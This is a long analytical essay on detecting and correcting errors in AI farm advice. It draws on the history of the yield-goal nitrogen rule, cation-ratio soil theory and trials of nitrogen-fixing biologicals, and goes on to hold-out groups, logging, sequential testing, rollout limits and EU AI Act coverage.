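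Selective publication can make a product look effective when the full trial found no significant gain. *Performance of Selected Commercially Available Asymbiotic N-fixing Products* (Franzen, Camberato and colleagues, 2023) includes a University of Kentucky trial of Corteva's Utrisha at five nitrogen rates on two soils. Averaged over the rates, Utrisha brought no significant gain on either soil. But on one soil, the treated plots yielded 30 bushels per acre more than the untreated ones at one rate and 21 bushels less at another. A seller could publish only the 30-bushel gain without stating anything false.

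### One error on every farm

Suppose a thousand human agronomists miss the best nitrogen rate, some too high and some too low, with a standard deviation of 40 kg per hectare. A single AI adviser recommends 40 kg per hectare too much everywhere. On the invented profit curve, the average loss is $32 per hectare in both cases, so variety alone doesn't reduce the average loss from human advice.

Errors are easier to find when advice varies. The agronomists' clients apply many different rates in the same season, so anyone who collects their harvest data can see roughly where profit peaks, even if better farmers tend to choose better agronomists. When every farm is 40 kg above its best rate, the data don't show even roughly where that peak is.

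Using several AI models may not restore much of this variety, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

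Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar pattern in 15 newer models. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models of similar ability tended to give similar answers, even when different companies had built them.

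Neither study tested farm advice, and the models in the Colombian study answered without documents or web access. Models that draw on different local trials might disagree more. But many models have probably learned their agronomy from the same university bulletins, so a farmer who checks one chatbot's nitrogen rate against another's may get the same mistake twice. The experts and automated judges who grade the advice can also share that mistake.

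### The yield-goal rule

Human advisers can also repeat one error across a whole region, as they did with the yield-goal rule for nitrogen. Advisers using the best-known version told US farmers to apply 1.2 pounds of nitrogen for every bushel of maize they expected to harvest, or about 21 kg per tonne. George Stanford introduced the method in papers from 1966 and 1973 as a way to set nitrogen rates with less data. In *The Origins, Implications, and Consequences of Yield-Based Nitrogen Fertilizer Management*, Rodriguez, Bullock and Boerngen (2019) found that Stanford had derived the 1.2 from very little data, with questionable omissions and faulty statistics. They consider it understandable that advisers adopted a rough rule, because farmers needed guidance and trials were expensive.

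According to CropLife's *The Biotech Effect*, nitrogen rates rose every year between 1965 and 1985, and yields rose with them. This seemed to confirm the rule, but plant breeding and weed control were improving over the same period, so yields would have risen even if farmers had wasted much of the extra nitrogen. Fertiliser was also cheap, so farmers had little reason to test a lower rate.

Response trials at many sites exposed the error. The rule implies that fields with higher yields need more nitrogen, but Science Societies reports that large sets of trials showed no correlation between the optimum nitrogen rate and the yield at that rate. A soil that grows a large crop often supplies more of the nitrogen itself. In the trials the article compares from northern and southern Illinois, the rule would have recommended about 73 kg per hectare too much on prairie soils and about 22 kg too little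 in southern Illinois, even with the actual yield as the yield goal.

Evidence against the formula began to appear in the mid-1990s, more than 20 years after Stanford's second paper. Many states first responded by adjusting its numbers, as Ransom and colleagues describe. Most Midwestern public universities dropped the formula in the 1990s and early 2000s, but many growers kept using it because it was simple and familiar. In 2019, Rodriguez and colleagues found that nearly all the nitrogen software sold to farmers still used yield-based methods.

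Thorburn, Biggs and Puntel (2024), in *The nitrogen fertilizer conundrum*, conclude that even an accurate forecast of the coming crop's yield would be of little use for setting the nitrogen rate, because nitrogen losses and crop uptake vary so much. An AI adviser that combined an excellent yield model with the old yield-based formula could therefore give equally wrong advice while appearing more scientific.

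### The "ideal" soil

Researchers disproved a second piece of advice much sooner, but farmers still follow it. In 1945, Firman Bear and colleagues in New Jersey proposed that in an ideal soil, the positively charged particles that cling to clay are 65% calcium, 10% magnesium, 5% potassium and 20% hydrogen. William Albrecht, a prominent soil scientist in Missouri, promoted a similar balance. Farmers who follow it may buy lime or gypsum to change the ratio even when their soil already contains enough of each nutrient.

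Bear chose the figures largely because of cost, according to Kelling and Peters (2016) in *The Advisability of Using Cation Balance as a Basis for Fertilizer Recommendations*. Plants take up more potassium than they need when it is available, and filling the soil with cheaper calcium limits this waste. In one of Bear's own greenhouse experiments, the three highest-yielding soils averaged only 15% calcium.

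Albrecht's evidence confounded calcium with acidity. Menzies, Bell and Kopittke (2019), in *Exchangeable cations*, explain that Albrecht raised the share of calcium by mixing calcium-rich clay, at about pH 7, with very acidic clay, at about pH 3.6, so every increase in calcium also made the mixture less acidic. He concluded that the legumes had responded to the calcium and that acidity hardly mattered. But the plants formed no root nodules at pH 5 or below, however much calcium they had.

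Evidence against the ideal ratio appeared within four years. In 1949 Albert Hunter, who had worked with Bear, reported that he had tried ratios of calcium to magnesium from 0.25 to 31 and found none that was best for alfalfa. In 1983 E. O. McLean, a former student of Albrecht, published field trials in which the highest-yielding and lowest-yielding treatments had largely the same range of ratios. Kopittke and Menzies (2007), in *A Review of the Use of the Basic Cation Saturation Ratio*, found no support for an ideal ratio in studies of soil chemistry, biology or structure. When Menzies was asked to speak on the subject in 2004, he thought the request foolish, and he received the same request 15 years later.

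The advice has persisted despite all this. In *Base cation saturation ratios vs. sufficiency level of nutrients*, Culman, Brock and colleagues (2021) report that more than half of the organic maize farmers who responded to a survey in four US states used the approach. In a separate survey of 51 university soil scientists, 78% agreed that it had no scientific merit and none disagreed, though only six had done research on it.

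Culman and colleagues offer a good explanation for why the theory survives. On acid soil, lime reduces the acidity and often also brings calcium close to its "ideal" share. A farmer who limes to balance the soil can get a real improvement and credit the balance rather than the lower acidity, much as Albrecht did. On soil that isn't acid, the farmer may pay for gypsum that does nothing and, without an untreated strip for comparison, never find out. The theory is also partly true, because an extreme excess of magnesium can keep roots from getting enough calcium. According to Kelling and Peters, its main promoters are businesses that sell lime and gypsum.

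Many of these farmers say they use the ratio mainly for soil structure, but the evidence against it is stronger for yield. Culman and colleagues cite a count of only 15 peer-reviewed studies between 1930 and 2008, seven of them field trials, and soil structure can take decades to change. Some of the claimed benefits therefore can't be ruled out, but there is little evidence for them.

### Nitrogen from bacteria

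Independent researchers tested the nitrogen-fixing products sooner after they came on the market. Universities in ten US states ran 61 site-years of trials, mostly on maize, and published the results together in April 2023. They compared crops grown with and without each product at the same nitrogen rate, a comparison that Kaiser found missing from much of the sellers' data.

| Product and crop | What the seller told Jenkins | Site-years | Site-years with a yield gain |
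|---|---|---|---|
| Envita on maize | 8 bushels per acre more, 80% of the time | 13 | 1 |
| Utrisha on maize | Over 300 trials support its yield claims | 11 | 0 |
| ProveN and ProveN 40 on maize | Replaces up to 40 pounds of nitrogen per acre | 27 | 1 |
| MicroAZ-ST on maize, and all trials on other crops | | 10 | 0 |

The two successes are about as many as chance would produce. When a product does nothing, half of the false positives are gains, which is 2.5% of trials at the 5% level and 5% at the 10% level. If all 61 site-years had used the same level, that would be about 1.5 false gains at the 5% level or about three at the 10% level. The universities used a mixture of the two, so the expected number is about two.

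Both gains came in 2020, one with ProveN at Waseca, Minnesota, and one with Envita at Novelty, Missouri. Chance should produce about as many losses as gains. In a strip trial near Le Sueur, Minnesota, strips with Envita yielded 9 bushels per acre less than strips without it, a significant difference at the 10% level. Franzen and colleagues list this trial only as one without a benefit.

These counts don't prove that the products never work, because a small trial can easily miss a small gain. Corteva was right that researchers should combine the results. The University of Nebraska did so for 11 trials of ProveN and ProveN 40, and found an average of 235 bushels per acre with the products and 234 without, not a significant difference. Azotic, which makes Envita, also told Jenkins that spraying it on the leaves gives the most consistent results, and only one of the 13 maize trials used that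 method. But Azotic's 80% may include every increase, however small, and a product with no effect would show an increase about half the time.

Later trials gave slightly more mixed results. NDSU's *Five site-years of nitrogen fixing biologicals in spring wheat* reports on Envita and Utrisha in North Dakota from 2023 to 2025. In one of the four site-years where wheat responded to nitrogen, yields rose by 11 bushels per acre with Envita and 5.4 with Utrisha. The researchers suggest that the wheat fed the bacteria more because it was short of nitrogen all season. That is possible, but wheat in the plots with no nitrogen fertiliser should have been even shorter of nitrogen, and the products had no effect there. Both gains were also measured against the same untreated plots, so if those plots happened to yield poorly, both products would have looked good.

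The earliest trial was in 2019, and the combined report appeared about four years later. This was faster than the yield-goal case because the sellers had made a specific claim about yield, any university could test it in one season, and the researchers had no product to sell. An AI adviser that gives thousands of different recommendations and changes every few months would be harder to test this way.

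### Whether a single adviser is easier to correct

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that having one algorithm make all the decisions of a certain kind is less dangerous than many critics suppose. Their main example is hiring. They suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every employer uses the same algorithm, because the outcomes depend directly on one system instead of many.

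The argument has some force in farming. Anyone with access to a central adviser could ask it about a thousand invented fields that differ only in expected yield. If it always recommended more nitrogen for higher yields, the test would reveal the yield-goal rule in an afternoon. Nobody could have questioned thousands of fertiliser dealers this way in 1980. Correction could also be much faster. Farmers and software kept using the yield-goal rule long after the universities dropped it, but the operator of a central adviser could remove it for every user at once.

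Hedden and Raghavan consider a lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to a single algorithm. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options of unknown quality, with everyone picking whichever had done better so far. Everyone saw all the earlier results in one version, while separate groups saw only their own in the other. The separate groups' results, once combined, identified the better option more often, because early bad luck could lead one group to abandon that option without affecting the rest. Similarly, if an AI adviser first tried 150 kg of nitrogen in a very wet year and yields were poor, it might abandon that rate on every farm.

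In hiring, competition forces some variety because two employers can't hire the same person for full-time jobs, but nothing stops every farmer from applying 190 kg. Hedden and Raghavan reply that large online platforms already experiment deliberately, and that a few users who ignore the recommendations can provide enough variety. Many farmers do ignore advice, but for their own reasons, which brings back confounding.

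They also suggest combining many algorithms into one. In their simulations, this worked at least about as well as keeping the algorithms separate, and often better, but the algorithms started from independent information. The Colombian law study shows that the benefit can be much weaker when models make the same mistakes.

A central adviser is therefore easier to correct once someone knows what is wrong with it. But an auditor in 1980 would probably have approved the yield-goal rule, because the error became clear only from fields that received other nitrogen rates.

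## Monitoring advice in use and correcting it

An operator can find errors like the yield-goal rule after launch only if it knows what advice each farm received and some fields still receive other advice. Both require planning before launch, because nobody can recreate a lost record or a missing comparison group after the harvest.

### What to record from the first day

Suppose the maize field in the earlier example yields badly in October. By then the operator may have replaced the model, and the farmer may not remember a conversation from March. These records (the entries are invented) would help the operator work out what happened:

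| Record | Entry for the maize field | What the operator can learn from it later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, with its instructions and document library | Version 3.2, library of 1 March | Which other farms received advice from the same source |
| Inputs | Soybean last year, soil test from 2024, spring forecast | Whether the fault lay in the data or in the advice |
| Advice, word for word | 150 kg of nitrogen per hectare, a third of it at sowing | What the farmer actually heard, including translation errors |
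| Stated confidence | 80% chance that the best rate is between 120 and 190 kg | Whether the adviser is overconfident |
| Expected result | 12.3 tonnes per hectare | How far the harvest fell short |
| What the farmer did | 165 kg, with the second dose two weeks late | Whether this harvest tests the advice at all |
| Alternative rejected | 190 kg, expected to yield 12.4 tonnes | How close the decision was |

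At the earlier prices, the lower rate saves $40 of nitrogen per hectare and costs $16 of grain. The operator can therefore see from the record the reason for the recommendation and which comparison would test it.

The adviser should state its confidence as a number, because a word like "probably" can't be scored. If it gives ranges with 80% confidence, about 80% of the best rates found in response trials should fall inside them. If only half do, the ranges are too narrow. On an ordinary farm nobody observes the best rate, so the operator can only compare the expected yield with the actual yield, which tests the forecast more than the advice.

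The simplest way to find out what the farmer did is a short call after the fertiliser has been spread. If the farmer doesn't answer, the response should be recorded as "unknown", since assuming that everyone followed the advice would make the advice look more or less effective than it was.

Records also have to outlast the crop. The EU AI Act's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to keep automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Farmers in northern Europe sow winter wheat around October and harvest it in August, so an operator who deleted records after six months would lose the sowing advice before the harvest. For advice about phosphorus, operators need to keep records for a decade or more. These records should identify the field as well as the user, because farmers change phones and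 rent out land.

### Keeping a comparison after launch

The most direct comparison is a hold-out group, made up of users chosen at random who keep the old advice after everyone else has moved to the new version. The earlier formula for an equal-sized trial, 2 × 7.84 × (s/d)² farms in each arm, includes the 2 because both averages are uncertain. After launch, so many farms have the new advice that their average is almost exact, and the 2 drops out. To detect a 3% loss when yields vary by 25% between farms, the hold-out needs

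n = 7.84 × (25/3)² ≈ 545 independent farms.

If the operator holds out whole villages of 20 farms, and the within-village correlation is 0.1, it needs to hold out 2.9 times as many farms, or about 1,580 in 79 villages. That is enough whether the service has a million farms or ten million. But the operator also has to measure harvests on many farms with the new advice. If it surveyed only 79 villages with the new advice, the power would fall from 80% to about 50%.

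An operator who plans to give every village the new version eventually can stagger the rollout, drawing lots for the order in which villages join and using those still waiting as the comparison. The waves have to be at least a harvest apart, or every village will have joined before the first results come in. The operator should compare villages only within the same season. When harm builds up slowly, the operator should also avoid comparing later villages with the earliest ones. Soils in the earliest villages may already be running low on phosphorus, which would make the advice look harmless in the villages that have just joined.

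Neither method shows which rate would have been better than both versions' advice, but small random variation in the recommended rates can. Suppose the adviser recommends 215 kg of nitrogen per hectare on fields like the one with the invented yield curve, where the best rate is 175 kg. The operator changes the recommendation to 200 kg for a random half of the farms and 230 kg for the rest. The farms with the lower rate would earn about $48 more per hectare. With yields varying by 25%, about 1,300 farms at each rate would be enough to detect this difference, or four times as many if only half of the farmers followed the advice. The harvest data would then show an error even if every farm shared it.

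The variation costs the average farmer $4.50 per hectare on the invented curve, and probably less on real fields. According to University of Illinois Extension's *How MRTN works and the economics behind nitrogen rates* (2026), rates within 12 to 14 pounds per acre (about 13 to 16 kg per hectare) of the state's recommendation typically come within $1 per acre of the maximum return. That range is a sensible limit for random variation in nitrogen advice.

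Check strips test the agronomy with far fewer farms. The farmer follows the advice across the field but treats one strip in the usual way. *Single-Strip Spatial Evaluation Approach for Easier, More Meaningful On-Farm Research* (Srinivasagan, Ramos Tanchez and colleagues, 2023) explains how to run the single-strip trials mentioned earlier. The strip should be two to four combine widths wide, and the analysis needs yield maps from at least three earlier years. In one example field, the treatment very probably added at least 1.7 tonnes per hectare in areas with high, stable yields but brought no gain elsewhere.

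Because a single strip can lie on a wet patch, the operator should choose its position at random and combine results from many farms. By the earlier formula, a trial on about 70 farms with one pair of strips each could detect a 3% difference. The farmers would probably be volunteers with modern machinery, so the operator would still need a hold-out to test the service as a whole.

### Whether it is fair to withhold or vary advice

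A hold-out keeps some farmers on the old advice, which the operator hopes to improve on. This is easiest to defend while nobody knows which version is better, and when the old advice is at least as good as what farmers could get elsewhere. The possible loss from a hold-out is also much smaller than the possible loss from bad advice that goes undetected. Suppose each farm has one hectare and harvests $1,750 of grain. If the new advice raises yields by 3%, holding back 1,580 farms costs them about $83,000 a season. If it lowers yields by 3% and a million farms follow it without anyone noticing, they lose over $52 million a season.

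The farmers who wait in the hold-out aren't the ones who gain most from the knowledge, and a poor household may be unable to absorb even a small loss. The operator should tell users that it compares versions, let them opt out, choose villages by lot, and compensate farmers if the version they received turns out clearly worse. It could also spread the burden by letting villages take turns in the hold-out, but a village that switches every year can't reveal a harm that takes five years to appear.

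If the old version recommends a banned pesticide or a dangerous dose, every user needs the correction at once, so advice like that should never be part of a comparison. Random variation is also fair only between options that an agronomist could defend. Moving a nitrogen rate by 15 kg barely changes the payoff, but a farmer could lose the crop if a spray is randomly delayed by a week.

### False alarms from repeated looks

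With a comparison in place, the operator will want to know whether the advice is failing for particular groups of users. Suppose it divides users into 40 groups by crop and region and tests each group for a difference every season, at the usual 5% level. Even if the advice is equally good for every group, the tests will produce an average of two false alarms per season. If the groups are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a season is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Staff who regularly investigate false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

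Dividing the 5% significance level by 40 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a season to about 5%, but each group then needs about twice as many farms for the same power, and most groups already have too few. If the operator spreads the 79 hold-out villages across 40 groups, each gets about two, which is enough to reliably detect only a loss of around 19% or more.

A pooled estimate moves each group's result towards the average effect across all groups, and moves it further when the result is noisy. Suppose that average is zero, true effects vary between groups with a standard deviation of 3%, and a group with two hold-out villages shows a loss of 15%, with a standard error of 6.7%. The pooled estimate keeps only 3²/(3² + 6.7²), or about 17%, of the apparent loss, which leaves a loss of 2.5% and roughly an 82% chance that the advice is doing some harm there. That justifies sending an agronomist,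 but not yet withdrawing the advice.

Pooling makes unusual cases harder to detect. If the document library has a wrong dose only for the crop this group grows, the group's 15% loss may be entirely real, and pooling would hide most of it. The operator should therefore also look at the unpooled results, and use separate groups where it has reason to expect different effects.

Checking the same comparison every season also raises the false positive rate. Sequential tests set stricter thresholds to keep that rate at 5% across all planned checks. The table shows the average loss that would trigger an alarm with 79 hold-out villages and five yearly checks, for an ordinary test and two standard sequential tests. Of the sequential tests, Pocock's is equally strict every year, while O'Brien–Fleming is very strict at first and relaxes later.

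| Seasons of data | Ordinary 5% test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Reducing false alarms also delays the detection of real losses. If the advice causes a 3% loss, the ordinary test would detect it after the first harvest 80% of the time, Pocock's rule 65% of the time and the O'Brien–Fleming rule only 4% of the time. Medical trials often use the O'Brien–Fleming rule because it loses almost no power by the final look. For advice already in use, Pocock's rule is usually better because each extra season exposes every user to the loss again.

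Overseers can respond to fast, severe harm without such a test. One credible report that a recommended spray killed a crop is enough to pause that recommendation while someone investigates, because a one-day pause does little harm.

### How fast to expand

An operator can limit the damage from undetected errors by limiting how many farms receive new advice before the results are in. One simple rule is

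farms exposed ≤ B / (L × T).

- **B** is the total loss that the operator could afford to compensate.
- **L** is the largest loss per farm in a season that the evidence can't yet rule out.
- **T** is the number of seasons the loss would last, counting both the time before anyone detects it and the time needed to repair it.

Better evidence reduces L, while long delays and harm that is hard to reverse increase T. With an invented budget of $1 million and the same one-hectare farms, the rule gives these limits:

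| New advice and evidence so far | L | T | Most farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide choice, reviewed by experts only | $1,750 (the whole crop) | 1 | 570 |
| Nitrogen rate, reviewed and scored on archived trials | $350 (20%) | 1 | 2,860 |
| The same nitrogen advice after one season without a difference | $104 (6%) | 1 | 9,600 |
| Stopping phosphorus, after one good harvest | $350 (20%) | 6 | 480 |

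The operator can raise the herbicide limit within weeks, once the first 570 farms have sprayed without damage, but must wait for a harvest before raising the nitrogen limit. The 6% in the third row assumes a randomised comparison with 143 villages on each version, and an effect that varies between seasons by two percentage points. Comparing that many villages would by itself narrow the uncertainty to about 2%, but next year's weather may suit the advice less well. One good harvest is little evidence that the phosphorus advice is sound while crops can still draw on the soil's reserve. The last row allows four seasons for the harm to appear and two to repair it.

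The rule works only if L is set honestly, and an operator under pressure to grow will be tempted to set it too low, so someone without a stake in growth should set it. The rule also leaves out what farmers lose while waiting for good advice. Where the existing advice is very poor, that loss may justify a larger budget.

### What learning algorithms can do with late results

Many online services use bandit algorithms, which keep trying several options and gradually send more users to whichever is doing best. Versions for delayed feedback can keep assigning users while outcomes are outstanding, and avoid counting a missing result as a failure. This matters in farming because some harvests come in earlier than others. If an algorithm learned from each result as it arrived, an adviser that favoured early-maturing varieties would have a head start every year.

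An algorithm that advises a million farmers in one spring makes all of its recommendations before the first yield arrives, and over ten years it gets only about ten chances to update from harvests. It also treats a season's results as more informative than they are unless its model includes the weather the farms share. Suppose two versions of the advice are equally good in the long run, but the difference between them varies by two percentage points from season to season. With 79 hold-out villages, one version would look significantly better in over a third of seasons, and a bandit algorithm would move farms to it because of the weather.

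Collecting past experiments has the same difficulty. The forecasting method that Hartog and colleagues tested at DoorDash needs at least as many finished experiments as it has early measurements, and usually many more. An operator that ran 40 regional comparisons every season would pass DoorDash's 196 experiments in five years, but the 40 from any one season would share much of the same weather.

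A bandit algorithm can still help decide how many villages should get each version next season. The operator should set a minimum share for each version, so that one misleading year doesn't end the comparison. The operator should also record the probability of each assignment, so that others can analyse the results properly, and exclude dangerous options, because a bandit learns that an option is bad by trying it on people.

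### How the Maximum Return to Nitrogen rates change

Agronomists in the US Midwest have re-estimated their nitrogen advice from accumulating trials for two decades. *Corn Nitrogen Rate Calculator Website* (Sawyer, 2020) describes the method, which seven states adopted from 2005. Each state collects its own trials of how yield responds to nitrogen and fits a curve to each trial. For a given region, previous crop, and corn and nitrogen prices, the calculator computes the profit from nitrogen at every rate in each relevant trial, then averages the results for each rate across trials. It recommends the rate with the highest average profit and also gives the range of rates that are nearly as profitable.

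New trials therefore change the advice without requiring a new rule. In *Corn Nitrogen Rate Calculator Web tool update*, Sawyer (2007) reported adding 18 trials of maize after soybean to the Iowa database, for a total of 164. After the wet spring of 2013 the total reached 246, and Sawyer reported that recommended rates rose slightly. South-east Iowa became a separate region in the calculator in 2016 (Sawyer, 2016, *Corn Nitrogen Rate Calculator Website Update*).

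The rise after 2013 was small because the database averages over many seasons. When 18 of 164 trials are new, they carry 11% of the weight. If their optimum rates were 60 kg per hectare above the rest, the recommendation would rise by about 7 kg. Averaging protects farmers from an overreaction to one wet spring, but it also makes the advice lag behind a lasting change.

Optimum rates have been rising by about 2.7 kg per hectare a year, as noted earlier, though ENN's *Ideal Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates in Corn Belt Have Been Climbing for Decades* reports that researchers had thought they were static. At that pace, advice based evenly on the last 20 years of trials will be about 28 kg too low, and advice based on the last ten years about 15 kg too low. Illinois recently removed trials more than ten years old. On these figures, that is worthwhile even though using fewer years increases the random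 error in the average. If the average optimum varies by 30 kg between years, that error grows from about 7 kg with 20 years of data to about 10 kg with ten.

The change varies by region. Minnesota added trials from 2022 to 2024 and raised its suggested rates by about 11 kg per hectare, but only for maize without irrigation. *Updated Corn Nitrogen Rates* (Kaiser and Fernandez, 2025) reports little or no increase on irrigated sandy soils. In Ohio, the rate that maximises yield did not change significantly in 45 years, according to Ohio State University Extension, even though the yield at that rate rose by 52%. If an operator corrected old advice by applying the Iowa trend to every region, some of the new advice would be wrong.

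The method also depends on someone paying for trials. Sawyer warned in 2020 that the recommendations would become outdated unless trials continued. Iowa has since greatly expanded its trials, and 620 were designed for 2025. These came from only 141 farmers, however, so they sample fewer farms than there are trials.

N-FACT, Iowa's replacement for the calculator, uses data from these trials. Iowa State University estimates that farmers could save $432 million a year by switching from the old rates to the new ones. Spread over the state's roughly 13 million acres of maize, that is about $82 per hectare. On the invented profit curve, a gain that large would require the old rate to be wrong by 64 kg per hectare on every farm. The estimate comes from the tool's developers, and randomly assigning farms to follow one tool or the other for a season would be a much better test.

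### Telling a bad rule from a bad season

After a poor harvest, an operator may change advice that was right. In Iowa, an adviser that always recommended the previous year's average optimum would have been 33 kg per hectare too low in 2024 and 61 kg too high in 2025. On the invented profit curve, those errors would have cost about $96 per hectare over the two years. Keeping to the 2023 optimum of 220 kg would have cost about $38. Two years is little evidence, but it shows how correcting advice after every season can make it worse.

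The comparison group gives the best evidence about why results were poor. If farms given the old advice and farms given the new advice both did badly, the likelier cause is the season or something else they share, although both versions could contain the same error. If only the farms given the new advice did badly, the operator should check the records to see whether they followed it and whether the inputs were correct. The operator can then test the rule on archived trials from similar seasons. If the rule failed in those too, it is a bad rule for that kind of weather, even if it does well on average.

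Field measurements can test a particular explanation, such as the extra nitrogen that Iowa's soils probably released in 2025. A strip without fertiliser shows how much nitrogen the soil supplied on its own, but only 32 of Iowa's 620 trials that year included one, according to Iowa Corn. Adding such strips on a few farms in each region would let an operator check this explanation every season. Tools can then account for the cause in their advice, as N-FACT already does with expected weather and the nitrogen left in the soil.

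### Withdrawing advice and checking the fix

Removing a bad rule from the adviser protects future users, but many farmers will already have acted on it. Suppose that on 10 June an operator finds that its adviser ignored nitrogen lost in heavy rain, and recommended 40 kg per hectare too little on 6,000 maize fields. The records of what farmers did divide them into groups that need different messages:

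| Situation | Fields | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Second dose not yet applied | 2,000 | Apply the corrected rate |
| All nitrogen applied, maize still short enough for machinery | 2,500 | Consider a top-up, with its cost and expected gain |
| Maize too tall to fertilise | 1,500 | Nothing to do this season; how to claim compensation |

A message that only announced an error would leave farmers unsure what to do. If the adviser had recommended too much nitrogen and farmers had already applied it, they couldn't remove it from the soil, so the useful message would be about the next crop. If the adviser had recommended a dangerous spray, the operator should tell farmers to stop using it at once and send replacement advice later, after someone has checked it.

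The operator should send the correction by the same route as the original advice and phone any farmers who don't confirm receiving it. Some people will have heard the advice from a neighbour or a dealer, so the operator should also inform extension offices and local radio.

A wrong recommendation may come from a faulty weather feed, an outdated document, a translation error or the model itself. Correcting only the recommendation that someone complained about leaves the cause in place. The operator should search its records for every recommendation that used the same source, including those for other crops.

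The operator will also need a season to learn whether the fix works in the field, but some checks are quicker. It can run the saved questions through the old and corrected versions and see whether the faulty answers changed and the others stayed the same. It can score the corrected version on archived trials that it didn't use to design the fix, and ask agronomists to review the changes. During the season, it can use early measurements that have passed the earlier test. An operator with land can also follow its own advice there. For example, the University of Nebraska (2026) applied its updated nitrogen recommendations at its research centre in eastern Nebraska in 2025.

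The harvest check needs its own comparison group, because the worst results in one season usually improve in the next, with or without a fix. The group that showed a 15% loss earlier had an estimated true loss of 2.5%. Even if the fix did nothing, the group's next result would on average be a loss of about 2.5%, and the operator could easily credit the fix with the 12.5-point improvement. If the old advice is too harmful to keep using, the comparison farms can follow the official guide instead.

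### Who should hold the data and run the checks

The operator has to keep the detailed records, since nobody else sees every question and answer, but others should evaluate them too. A university or public research institute could hold the list of which villages received which version, collect the harvest results and publish them without the operator's approval. Farmers should decide who else sees the data from their fields. Many analyses don't need individual records. The method of Hartog and colleagues, for example, needs only group averages.

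Outside partners already take part in some checks. Rural 21 describes user testing of FarmerChat that runs until 2027 with the International Food Policy Research Institute. The testing covers usability, surveys, usage data and expert review of the answers, but the article doesn't list a comparison of harvests.

Trial results are most useful in a public archive, where any operator can test its adviser on them. Fertilizer Daily (2026) describes FRST, a public US archive of 2,828 fertiliser trials with a standard economic analysis. The institute that runs the checks could hold back the newest trials until it has scored the current advisers on them, so that the trials don't enter the models' training data first.

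European law requires little of this monitoring for farm advice. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists eight areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk, including education, employment and credit, but not agriculture. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of regulated products such as tractors. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems used only for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that keeps a driverless tractor from hitting people could therefore be high-risk. A stand-alone chatbot that recommends a nitrogen rate almost certainly isn't, and one that recommends a poisonous dose probably isn't either, because it isn't part of a regulated machine.

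The EU AI Act's chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, but only if the system is high-risk. EU product liability rules treat software as a product, but they exclude damage to property used only for professional purposes, which probably includes commercial crops.

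Governments and charities that pay for an adviser can fill part of this gap by requiring lasting records, a hold-out group and an independent analysis of harvests as conditions of funding. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which funders could adapt for farm advice.
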